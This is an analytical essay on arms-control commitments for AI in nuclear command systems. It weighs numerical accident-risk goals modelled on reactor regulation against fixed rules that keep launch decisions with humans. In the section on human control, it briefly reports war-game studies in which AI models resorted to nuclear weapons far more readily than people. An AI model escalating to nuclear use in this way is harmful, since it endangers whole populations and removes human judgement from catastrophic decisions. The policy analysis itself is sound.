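# Technology-neutral arms-control commitments for AI in nuclear forces

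## Nuclear command systems, AI and the kinds of commitment states can make

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Every nuclear-armed state has such a system, and each arranges it differently. Several of these states are modernising their nuclear forces while their armed services adopt artificial intelligence, and the two programmes are starting to overlap. Arms control therefore now has to address what these states could promise one another about AI in nuclear forces, and how to word those promises. An obligation is technology-neutral if it applies whatever technology a state uses, now or later.

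The underlying danger is accidental launch, meaning nuclear use that results from technical failure, false information or unauthorised action. Some writers distinguish between these causes and use "inadvertent" only for a war that leaders start without having wanted one, for example because they believed a false warning.

### From sensor to launch crew

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 ground, space and airborne systems, and a Congressional Budget Office projection that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

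Early warning, one part of NC3, starts with infrared satellites that detect missile launches around the world. Ground radars then track the missiles as they approach. Both feed a system that assesses whether North America, US forces or US allies are under attack. The system draws on two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be enough to produce a convincing false alarm.

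Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), describes the processing of infrared and radar data for missile warning as already highly automated. He thinks AI could compare a new track with records of earlier launches or add intelligence about the other side's readiness, and that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated process. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, casts doubt on this by pointing out that a program that has only sensor data cannot recognise a false attack that looks right on every sensor, such as the one a training tape once produced on a US warning computer.

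If the assessment points to an attack, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and the country's most senior officers, who describe the threat and explain the options. AI could be used here as decision support, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options for the people who decide. Long describes a range of possible steps, starting from the "Black Book", the binder of reference material that Presidents now have. An aide could put the same pages on a tablet, and a later version could link them to databases. The software might then offer information that the President seems to want but has not asked for. The most advanced version would recommend courses of action, with the arguments for and against. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but Long thinks each probably adds risk.

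Only the US President can order a nuclear launch, and the Congressional Research Service's brief on the authority to launch nuclear forces notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that. Detection, assessment and transmission use up part of that time, so by some estimates fewer than 10 minutes would be left for the President to take in the warning and choose a response. This time pressure explains much of the appeal of faster software. In principle, a machine could also make the decision itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal for this, though Long can imagine it appealing to a leader who wants retaliation to be certain and trusts no successor or subordinate to carry it out.

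To give the order, the President proves his identity to officials at the Pentagon with codes from a card that he carries at all times. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, then implements it. The orders go out as Emergency Action Messages, by landline or on various radio frequencies, and aircraft relay them to submarines. AI could find a surviving route for a message after an attack has cut the usual ones, and Long considers this one of the less risky uses. He considers it far more dangerous to let software redesign a US attack as it unfolds, for instance by assigning a second missile to a target after the first one fails. He thinks this would be dangerous even if the President had authorised the software.

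A leader's launch order passes down a human chain of command to the launch crews, and no known system lets the leader ignite a missile's engines directly. The chain must deliver authorised orders and prevent a launch when there is no such order, and these two aims are in tension. Software that checks whether a message is genuine would affect both. Congress addressed this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which lists the validation of messages from command authorities among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

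Much nuclear work happens outside this chain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the five functions that US doctrine recognises. The path of a warning covers three of them: situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The other two are planning and force management, which includes training, maintenance and logistics. AI can predict when a missile part will fail or help plan a bomber's route, and machine-learning tools already help American analysts do the initial processing of the satellite images that planners use to choose targets.

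Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about systems that are not formally nuclear. An analyst might use a language model to prepare an intelligence assessment for a conventional purpose. That assessment can then inform the advice a President hears, and nobody in the conference may know that AI shaped it. A commitment limited to "AI in NC3" would not cover this use, but extending it to every way AI could influence the advice would bring in most of a modern military's information systems.

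### What "AI" covers, and how it fails

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and an engineer can at least in principle trace how an input led to an output. Such software can automate a great deal. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated command system, Perimetr, that would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership once someone had activated it and certain conditions held. It did not require machine learning, so a treaty that restricted "AI" and defined the term by today's methods could fail to cover a system like it.

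In machine learning, by contrast, the system adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, during training until they capture patterns in the data. It then applies those patterns to new inputs. Narrow systems do one well-defined task. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one example, software that Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. General-purpose models handle open-ended tasks with many parts. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers also build agents on these models, which are programs that act across networks with little or no human direction.

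The difference affects how far anyone can test the system. Engineers can check a missile classifier's answers against known launches, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for advice on whether to retaliate. Participants at the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists report added that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes it hard to certify a model as reliable in general.

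Several weaknesses of AI recur in the literature. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) begins with false output, as when a language model confidently states invented facts or a vision model detects objects that are not there. A second weakness is opacity. People generally cannot extract a rule from a trained model by inspecting its parameters, so an officer who asks why the system reports an attack may get no usable answer. Models are also vulnerable to adversaries, who might break into the system or feed it misleading data. Shanahan adds the possibility of forged audio or video of political leaders in a crisis.

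The fourth weakness lies with the users. People tend to defer to a machine's conclusions, which psychologists call automation bias, and Shanahan expects this to be worse under stress and time pressure. Saltini and Pan point out that operators who distrust a system may also hesitate over a correct warning. Both errors can happen even when the software works as designed.

All this is based mostly on how AI behaves outside nuclear command systems. Saltini and Pan call the discussion of its effects on nuclear risk "largely speculative", and Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. The weaknesses do occur in civilian products, but no public source shows how often they would get past the other checks in a warning system.

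### What is publicly known in 2026

The public knows very little about how states use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and well-placed people describe it differently. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Yet participants in workshops convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) had broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signals processing, and those at its 2026 roundtable took the same view. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since one expert may count a learned filter in a radar's software as AI in NC3 while another calls it ordinary signal processing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is the most cautious, stating that the public does not know how any particular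 country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control.

Most of the firmer evidence concerns the United States and uses of AI peripheral to nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that the agency responsible for US warheads uses AI to simulate them and study how they age. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continued on the cybersecurity of NC3.

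The appeal of AI is easiest to see in early warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a call for proposals, due in September 2026, for software to combine video, satellite, radar and intelligence data into a current picture of space and missile threats. The Pentagon wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts are to carry confidence scores and to support work that an analyst takes part in, work that a human only supervises, or "automated workflows". The call mainly concerns missile defence and is not evidence that such software feeds nuclear decisions. However, it shows how much the human role can vary within a single piece of software, depending on how the user sets it up.

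### What a commitment can look like

Arms control covers more than cuts to arsenals. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the term to agreements over the research, production, fielding or use of weapons, and over particular weapon features or applications. Some agreements, such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, keep the underlying technology from spreading. Others ban a weapon outright, limit how many a state may own, or permit the weapon but restrict its use. A commitment about the computers and procedures in a state's own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be a control on features and applications, since it would not have to reduce the number of warheads.

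Such promises also differ in legal force. A treaty legally binds its parties, and many treaties set out how states can withdraw and settle disputes. A political pledge is a joint statement that creates no legal duty, such as the US and Chinese leaders' November 2024 affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a unilateral declaration, one government announces its policy, as Washington did in its 2022 nuclear review, and a later government can change it without other states' consent. CNAS also counts customary law and unspoken mutual restraint as forms of arms control, and it judges success by whether states actually hold back.

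A commitment's legal form does not determine how precisely it is worded, so a treaty can be vaguer than a unilateral declaration. CNAS concludes from the historical cases that clarity and simplicity matter a great deal. The rule "no gas," for example, worked better than finer distinctions because each side knew what to expect of the other. CNAS also notes that verification, the gathering of evidence on whether a state is keeping its commitment, requires openness that can expose the weak points of the state's own forces, which is a serious difficulty for NC3.

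The main choice in wording a commitment, between prescriptive and performance-based rules, comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines a prescriptive rule as one that specifies the methods an applicant must use. A performance-based rule specifies a measurable outcome and leaves the methods open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk and Performance Concepts in the NRC's Approach to Regulation* illustrates the difference with skydiving. A performance-based law might require that the parachute open above 5,000 feet, without saying whether a ripcord, an automatic device or something else should open it. A prescriptive law would require the ripcord. If someone then invented a better device, only the prescriptive law would need an amendment. The Commission does not treat either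 style as always right; Kadambi's *Guidance for Performance-Based Regulation* (2002) explains how its staff should develop a performance-based option to weigh against more prescriptive ones.

A prescriptive rule for nuclear forces might require that only a person decide on a launch, or that no large language model process warning data. A safety goal would instead set a result, such as a maximum yearly probability of accidental launch, and let each state choose how to achieve it. Saltini and Pan argue for safety goals and hold that a human-in-the-loop rule is not technology-neutral. That second claim is open to dispute, because a rule that only a person may decide on a launch mentions no technology and applies even to a state with no AI. The rule does prescribe the means of safety, without setting how much safety those means must deliver. The ban on language models is also prescriptive, but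 it is tied to one technology, so it would become outdated sooner.

The parachute comparison makes a safety goal look easier to verify than it is. An inspector can read the altitude from every jump, but no state can wait for accidental launches to learn how often they occur. Someone would have to calculate the rate, and rivals would have to believe the calculation. A prescriptive rule is easier to state and remember, but two governments can both obey it and run very different risks. Each government could also review its own systems without a common rule, which would require less of every state but give the others less to rely on. Which kind of commitment can bind states whose systems differ?

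## The case for agreed safety goals

Saltini and Pan argue that states should agree on how safe their nuclear command systems must be and let each government choose how to meet that standard. They published the argument in December 2024, about three weeks after the US and Chinese leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They thought it too early to celebrate, because keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little about what they considered the more realistic danger, that an error somewhere in the system leads to an unintended launch. Both are at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research centre. Saltini specialises in AI and nuclear decision-making. Pan also writes on civil nuclear energy, and the proposal borrows its method from the regulation of power reactors.

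### The argument step by step

Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. Nuclear-armed states will integrate AI in different ways, because their doctrines, capabilities and threat perceptions differ. A state that thinks itself at a disadvantage may accept more risk in return for faster decisions.
2. AI changes faster than rules do. New systems will fail in new ways, and a fixed list of safeguards cannot always keep up.
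3. Rules about AI are exceedingly hard to verify, because software is intangible.
4. A human in the loop does not bound the risk. Operators may trust the machine too much or too little, it may work faster than they can supervise, and an error can spread through linked systems without anyone noticing.
5. States should therefore agree on the result, meaning how unlikely an accidental launch has to be, and each should find its own way of achieving it.

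The argument depends most on its premise about human control, because states that obey the same rule can run very different risks. The rule can still be useful, since a safeguard can reduce a risk without holding it below a known level. Saltini and Pan accept this, although they criticize human-in-the-loop pledges. They object to relying on human control alone, and they want Washington and Beijing to build on the pledge the two governments have already made.

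The pace of AI development is a reason to avoid rules that name a technology, but it hardly weakens a rule about who decides on a launch. The difficulty of verification is the weakest argument for safety goals. An inspector who cannot establish what a program does also cannot establish how likely it is to contribute to an accident, which would require understanding the rest of the command system as well. Safety goals are therefore also hard to verify, and may be harder to verify than prescriptive rules.

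### A general goal and a number

Under the proposal, states would first promise that AI in nuclear command and control will not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. They would then turn this general goal into measurable objectives, such as keeping the probability of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

A state could meet the general goal and miss the numerical limit, or the reverse. Suppose a command system without AI has a yearly accident probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and AI halves it. The state has met the general goal, but its risk is five times the numerical limit. If another state starts at 1 in 100,000,000 and AI makes an accident five times as likely, it has broken the general goal but is comfortably within the limit. Saltini and Pan do not say which of the two would prevail.

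Only the numerical goal is fully technology-neutral. The general goal covers only AI, so a state that made accidents more likely by other means, such as keeping more missiles ready for immediate launch, would not breach it. Saltini and Pan clearly want the broader scope, since they hold nuclear-armed states responsible for preventing accidents whether their systems run on floppy disks or frontier AI.

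They offer the figure as an illustration and give no derivation. It applies to each state separately. If nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the limit, and their accidents were independent, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere would be about 1 in 1.1 million per year, or 1 in 11,000 over a century. Whether that is tolerable is a political question. The authors concede that even the lowest achievable probability might be too high.

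Analysts in each state would list the ways an accident could begin, estimate the chance that every safeguard fails in each case, and add up the results. If the total exceeded the agreed limit, the state would have to remove a risky use of AI or strengthen the safeguards around it. The assessment would cover the model's reliability and transparency and where the state used it, since software that speeds up routine communication is less dangerous than software that recommends strikes. Two governments could both comply even if one put AI into early warning behind several independent checks and the other left it out altogether.

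Saltini and Pan would have the United States and China begin by reaching an agreement and jointly leading research into the methods and their limits. Other states would join later through talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the review process of the non-proliferation treaty, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The idea of a threshold has some diplomatic support outside the nuclear field. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, notes that 27 states and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on defining risk thresholds for AI. China did not sign that statement and declined to sign the document from the REAIM summit four months later, so any agreement with China probably has to be bilateral.

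### Half a century of reactor regulation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left it to work out what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulators in the 1950s had too little operating experience to calculate how likely an accident was. Instead, they postulated certain accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and used the results as an upper bound on the harm. This deterministic approach did not directly address how safe was safe enough, and nobody quantified the remaining risk.

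Numerical safety goals for nuclear reactors were proposed before anyone had a method to check them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by how often accidents of a given size would occur, with size measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. In 1973 the American regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The Reactor Safety Study provided the method in 1975 by mapping the sequences of failures that could end in a release of radioactive material and estimating their probabilities. Saltini and Pan's proposed figure for accidental launch is at roughly the same stage as the 1973 figure, since the research on how to calculate it is still to be done.

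The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned the idea into policy. A presidential commission and the NRC's Special Inquiry Group both urged the regulator to state its safety objectives and philosophy more clearly. In a letter of May 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of technical advisers, recommended quantitative goals. The committee admitted that engineering judgement would remain the main or only basis for decisions in many situations, and it wanted the numbers as yardsticks for that judgement.

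The committee's 1980 trial version shows how much a workable goal has to specify. It proposed limits on how often dangerous conditions occurred inside the reactor, on the risk of death to people living nearby, and on deaths in society as a whole. Each limit had two values, one that regulators would refuse to go beyond and a stricter one to aim for. Further improvements would depend on cost, with a tentative ceiling of $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. The committee also gave slightly more weight to one accident that killed many people than to many accidents that killed one or two each.

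In the trial version, the committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel, and a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. It set two limits because it doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than this, given sabotage, earthquakes and other events that might cause several failures at once. A reactor's containment building can hold back radioactive material after the fuel has melted, but nothing comparable protects the target of a ballistic missile in flight. Saltini and Pan's figure is a thousand times lower than the committee's goal for fuel melting, and a state would have to meet it entirely through safeguards that work before launch.

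States could still borrow the committee's approach by setting one limit on how often a warning system wrongly reports an attack and another on the chance that such a report leads to a launch. Saltini and Pan do not propose this, but it would split one extremely small probability into parts that are somewhat easier to examine.

The Commission issued a first policy statement in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted its final safety goals in August 1986. This completed a task the NRC had set itself after Three Mile Island, according to its *Development of Safety Policy*. The final statement had the two levels that Saltini and Pan later copied. Its qualitative goal was that running nuclear plants should not add significantly to the risks individuals and society face. Its benchmark was less than one large release of radioactive material from a reactor accident per 1,000,000 years of reactor operation.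 Travers (2001), then the NRC's executive director for operations, noted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the statement was not a regulation, although it influenced several regulatory actions.

The benchmark was hard to use because regulators had to decide what counted as a "large" release. In 1993 the NRC's staff judged the benchmark's figure more conservative than the safety goals and suggested that the agency stop trying to define "large release". Regulators turned to a different measure, the frequency of a large early release, and NRC staff discussed a guideline for it derived from the policy's health objectives (NRC 1998). Saltini and Pan mention only that the benchmark has since become more usable.

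Negotiators would have the same difficulty with "accidental launch". Saltini and Pan use accidental launch, inadvertent launch and accidental escalation to nuclear war interchangeably. A state could make an unauthorised launch less likely without reducing the risk of a leader acting on a false warning, so a treaty would have to specify which of these dangers the number covers.

### What regulators kept

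The Commission's general policy *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) committed the NRC to making more use of probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 study. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement*, this use had to stay within what the available methods and data could support, and it had to complement the existing deterministic rules rather than replace them.

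Saltini and Pan give two reasons why regulators kept some prescriptive requirements. An objective measure of performance is not always available, and risk assessment does not capture human behaviour, organisations and safety culture well. Regulators also kept defence in depth, the practice of layering independent safeguards. *General Provisions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, defines it as a way to compensate for uncertainties, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust. An extra layer may stop a failure that analysts did not think of and so left out of their calculations.

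Saltini and Pan write that early regulation, which depended entirely on redundant safety systems, gave suboptimal results. They want states to use risk estimates to decide where to put those systems. Regulators have found it hard to settle the balance between redundancy and risk estimates. In 1997, two years after the new policy, the NRC's advisers were still asking the Commission to state how much defence in depth it expected.

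The example of reactor regulators supports having a safety goal alongside a requirement that a person decide on a launch. This is a more modest conclusion than that of Saltini and Pan, who argue that prescriptive commitments create a false sense of security. The launch requirement is much like the fixed requirements that the regulators kept, since it adds a layer of protection whose value nobody can calculate precisely.

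The United States only recently adopted technology-neutral licensing rules for nuclear reactors. In 2012 the NRC told Congress that the prescriptive parts of its rules clearly focused on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and make up the existing American fleet. Designers of other types had to seek exemptions from requirements that did not fit. Congress later ordered a framework for all technologies, which became Part 53 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The NRC's *Part 53* calls it "technology-inclusive". It is an optional alternative to the older licensing rules and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

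Part 53 drops some fixed requirements, including the single-failure criterion. That criterion concerned what happens when one component stops performing its safety function, regardless of how much the component contributes to overall risk. Part 53 still requires defence in depth and includes deterministic analysis of certain accidents.

For other accidents, the rule doesn't set the kind of figure that Saltini and Pan want. The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an applicant to satisfy "risk performance objectives that are acceptable to" the NRC. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that applicants propose both the risk measures and the objectives. This gives designers a great deal of freedom, and it works because the NRC has the authority to reject a proposal. The most flexible version of civil regulation thus relies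 more on the regulator's judgement than a rule with a fixed number would.

The framework is still changing. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal to amend both Part 53 and the older rules. The final version is due to go to the Commission for review around the end of the year or early in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that a separate amendment, which the NRC finalised in October 2026, will let companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors they built under the government's energy and military demonstration programmes.

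### Where the analogy fails

A reactor company needs a licence from the NRC, which can refuse it. Under Part 53 the company must give the NRC complete and accurate information, and must report within two working days anything it identifies as having significant implications for public safety. The law protects employees who report violations, and a company that retaliates against them can lose its licence. No institution has this kind of authority over nuclear-armed states. Each government would propose its own method of calculation, accept its own result and announce it to rivals who could not check it. A government could appoint an independent domestic body to review its command system, which would probably improve the estimate, but other governments would still have to trust it.

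Inspection and data sharing raise a related problem. The NRC's rule on reusing government test data drew objections even though it concerned reactors in a single country. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared classified material could escape independent civilian oversight and worried about the government programmes' different risk thresholds. The NRC replied that it would continue its independent reviews. Data on nuclear command systems are far more sensitive than data on test reactors, and under an international safety goal the reviewers would include potential enemies.

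Civil reactors have also run for decades, so their operators can count how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. Nobody has a comparable record of how modern AI performs inside a warning system during a nuclear crisis. In this respect, analysts of AI in nuclear command are closer to the reactor regulators of the 1950s, who used deterministic bounds because they did not yet have the experience to do anything else.

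The most serious difference is probably the absence of an adversary. Part 53 explicitly excuses companies from designing a plant to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. Reactor owners have other security duties, but the rule leaves out the threat that a nuclear command system exists to face. Nobody arranges for a pump to fail when its failure would do the most harm, but an intruder may look for the one false input that gets past every check. One state can also change another's risk, since a large exercise or a cyber intrusion can make a false warning more believable. A government could therefore exceed its limit because of something a rival did, without changing its own system.

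Safety is also simpler for reactors, because operators can shut one down when in doubt and accept the loss of electricity. A nuclear command system has no such safe default because it must also deliver genuine orders, and Saltini and Pan's numerical limit covers only accidental use. They recognise that a state that feels strategically weak may accept more risk to gain speed. Such a state has the strongest reason to reject a strict common limit. A safety goal for nuclear forces needs the consent of the states it constrains, whereas the NRC could impose its rules on reluctant companies.

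Part of the analogy holds despite these objections. The 1979 advisers recommended numerical goals while knowing that many cases would depend on judgement, and the 1986 statement influenced regulation although it was not itself a regulation. A government could likewise use an agreed safety goal to question its own designers and justify spending on safeguards, even if it could never prove the figure to anyone else. That would be worthwhile, but it would give other states much less assurance than Saltini and Pan's phrase "uniform safety benchmark" suggests.

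The authors partly anticipate this, accepting that states may be unable to quantify the risk confidently. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose the inadequacy of relying on human control. This goes too far, because a failed attempt would show that nobody knows how safe human control makes the system, not that relying on it is inadequate. It would also show that nobody can tell whether a state is meeting a numerical goal, which is at least as damaging to their own proposal.

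### Saltini's later framework

Two months after the joint essay, Saltini returned to the subject in a policy brief for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. She still calls for thresholds and considers pledges of human oversight insufficient, but the brief contains no probability figure. Instead, she proposes the principle that an AI failure must not lead to miscalculation or increase the risk of a catastrophic outcome. She hopes that research based on this principle could lead to agreements among the five nuclear-weapon states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises.

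Saltini's framework assesses a use of AI by three variables: the technical attributes of the model, its role in or near the command system, and the degree of human control and redundancy around it. It builds on her earlier report for the European Leadership Network, which compared the risks of different branches of AI. If a state uses an opaque vision model in early warning without verification or backup, the brief rates the risk as high. The same kind of model could be beneficial if the state has largely dealt with its false outputs and its exposure to cyberattack, and uses it only as a redundant addition to other systems.

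The new principle is easier to explain than a probability, and a government can begin to apply it without agreeing on a calculation. It is also more absolute, because "never" permits no residual risk, whereas the 1986 goals were meant to define how much risk could remain. Read strictly, the principle resembles the single-failure criterion that Part 53 abandoned, since the test is whether the failure of one element could cause disaster, not how likely that is. Saltini does say that the three variables can help to quantify risk, but the brief moves back some way towards the deterministic style of regulation that the joint essay argued states should outgrow.

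The brief also distinguishes firmly between older rule-based software, basic machine learning and deep learning (the technique behind today's large models), arguing that their risks differ greatly. This need not contradict a technology-neutral commitment, since Saltini and Pan had already said that an assessment must take account of the technology even if the commitment does not. However, the distinction does mean that two states with the same obligation might need quite different expertise to check whether they are meeting it.

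Systems outside the formal command network, which worry both Saltini and Shanahan, pose a larger difficulty. A sound calculation would have to include them, and each one would increase the number of possible accident sequences. Saltini also says that one state's progress in AI may push others to match it, find ways to disrupt it or change their doctrines. An assessment of one country's equipment would miss that effect even if all its figures were correct.

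The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends a similar tool, a framework for assessing risk in US nuclear command systems. Its list of hazards includes the erosion of a state's assured ability to retaliate, which a limit on accidental launch would not cover. The proposal supports systematic risk assessment, though a national framework does not by itself commit any state to a common limit. Participants at the Federation's 2026 roundtable pointed out that AI models perform unevenly, which weakens the case for relying on such assessments. A model's average reliability reveals little about how it would behave in a nuclear crisis, and any probability based on that average would have the same limitation.

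## The case for fixed rules on human control

A numerical safety goal depends on calculations that rival governments cannot check, while a rule that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons requires none. The US and Chinese governments agree on very little about nuclear forces, but both have endorsed such a rule in the same words. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, two former US officials defended the rule and described how it came about. Pranay Vaddi was senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and was later at the White House.

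### What a simple prohibition offers

The rule is easy to state, and its clearest breach is easy to recognise. If a computer launches a missile that no person decided to launch, the state has broken the rule, however reliable the computer is and whatever method it uses. This also makes the rule hard to weaken without anyone noticing. To let a machine decide on a launch, a government would have to renounce its pledge or break it, and even if it did so in secret, its own officials would know they were breaking it. A numerical limit is easier to weaken, because a government could stay within it on paper by changing an assumption about how often a radar fails, and few people outside the project would understand the change.

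Two governments can also accept the rule while disagreeing about the danger. One may believe that AI will make its early warning more accurate, while the other may fear the opposite. Neither has to persuade the other before signing, and they do not need to agree on a list of accident sequences or see each other's failure data.

McGuire defends the rule on the grounds that a mistake in the first decision to use a nuclear weapon could be enormous, since no state has used one in war since 1945 and nobody can predict what would follow. He sees little disadvantage for the United States in keeping that decision with the President. The President would face a very stressful few minutes, but the system has backups even for an attack that kills the leadership. McGuire adds that AI models in recent war-game studies resorted to nuclear weapons much more readily than people did, though he accepts that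 this could change as models improve. Vaddi was more cautious about such games, because designers sometimes need the players to use a nuclear weapon to study what happens next.

Vaddi's own argument would hold even if machines became more accurate than people. He regards nuclear use as a political decision, in which a President weighs how the enemy's population will react, what the war is for and what the country will accept. If target analysis were all that mattered, he says, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. His concern is about who should be responsible for such a decision, and estimates of accident risk don't measure that.

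Leaders also have their own reason to keep the rule, since few want to give up authority over nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, finds little indication that India will move towards automating its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political control over the weapons takes priority. A promise that a government would keep anyway needs less enforcement, but it may also have less effect on what the government does. When McGuire suggested in 2021 that the United States should promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. The best reply to this objection is probably that states can give up a capability most easily before any of them has built a war plan around it.

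### How Washington and Beijing came to share a sentence

The American wording goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its 2021 final report recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. McGuire, who worked with the commission, insists that the recommendation covers only those decisions. He calls the common shorthand "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection.

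The idea became one sentence in a passage on unintended escalation in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's main statement of nuclear policy. McGuire thinks it got in almost because the Pentagon had bigger disputes to settle. Vaddi believes this was the first official policy of its kind among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. France and the United Kingdom adopted versions of it later that year.

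Washington then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that they would maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi describes this as much simpler and less expansive than the American policy, and he does not call it an agreement. The two governments included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, which he takes as evidence that they share an intention. Both men count it as a success because Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Neither explains why the Chinese version is narrower. Beijing may have found it easier to accept because a promise about one decision reveals less about warning and planning systems than a promise about everything that feeds into that decision.

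The American position has outlasted the administration that adopted it. In the 2026 interview, Vaddi cited a Pentagon spokesperson who had recently confirmed that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons and that no change was under consideration. Vaddi thinks it is harder to show that either country will abide by the shared statement, because that requires knowing how each military uses AI, which both keep secret.

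### How far each text reaches

The texts on human control differ mostly in how much of the command system they cover. The table below shows how five of them, on a plain reading, apply to software that filters data in a warning system and to software that picks new targets for missiles after a leader has ordered an attack.

| Text | Form | Scope | Filtering warning data | Picking new targets after an order |
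|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | National policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions | Human in the loop, if the filtering is critical | Human in the loop, if the choice is critical |
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Joint political statement | The same actions, for "sovereign decisions" | Human control and involvement, if critical | Human control and involvement, if critical |
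| US and China, November 2024 | Parallel political affirmation | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Outside the text | Unclear |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | National law | Nuclear safeguards, including "positive human actions" | Allowed, if the safeguards stay intact | Probably requires a human action |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | Non-binding resolution | All "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight |

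The word "informing" gives the Nuclear Posture Review a wide reach, because satellites, radars, intelligence assessments and the briefing officer all inform a President's decision. The word "critical" narrows that reach, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical. A filter that discards most radar returns before any officer sees them is arguably critical, but the officials who installed it could call it routine signal processing. The Review also covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it requires a human for the order to stop as well as the order to start, while the US–China sentence mentions only use.

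France, the United Kingdom and the United States kept most of this in their 2022 joint statement, but promised "human control and involvement" instead of a human in the loop. Involvement alone would be a weak requirement, since a clerk who forwards a machine's output is involved. Control is a stronger requirement, but the phrase does not define it.

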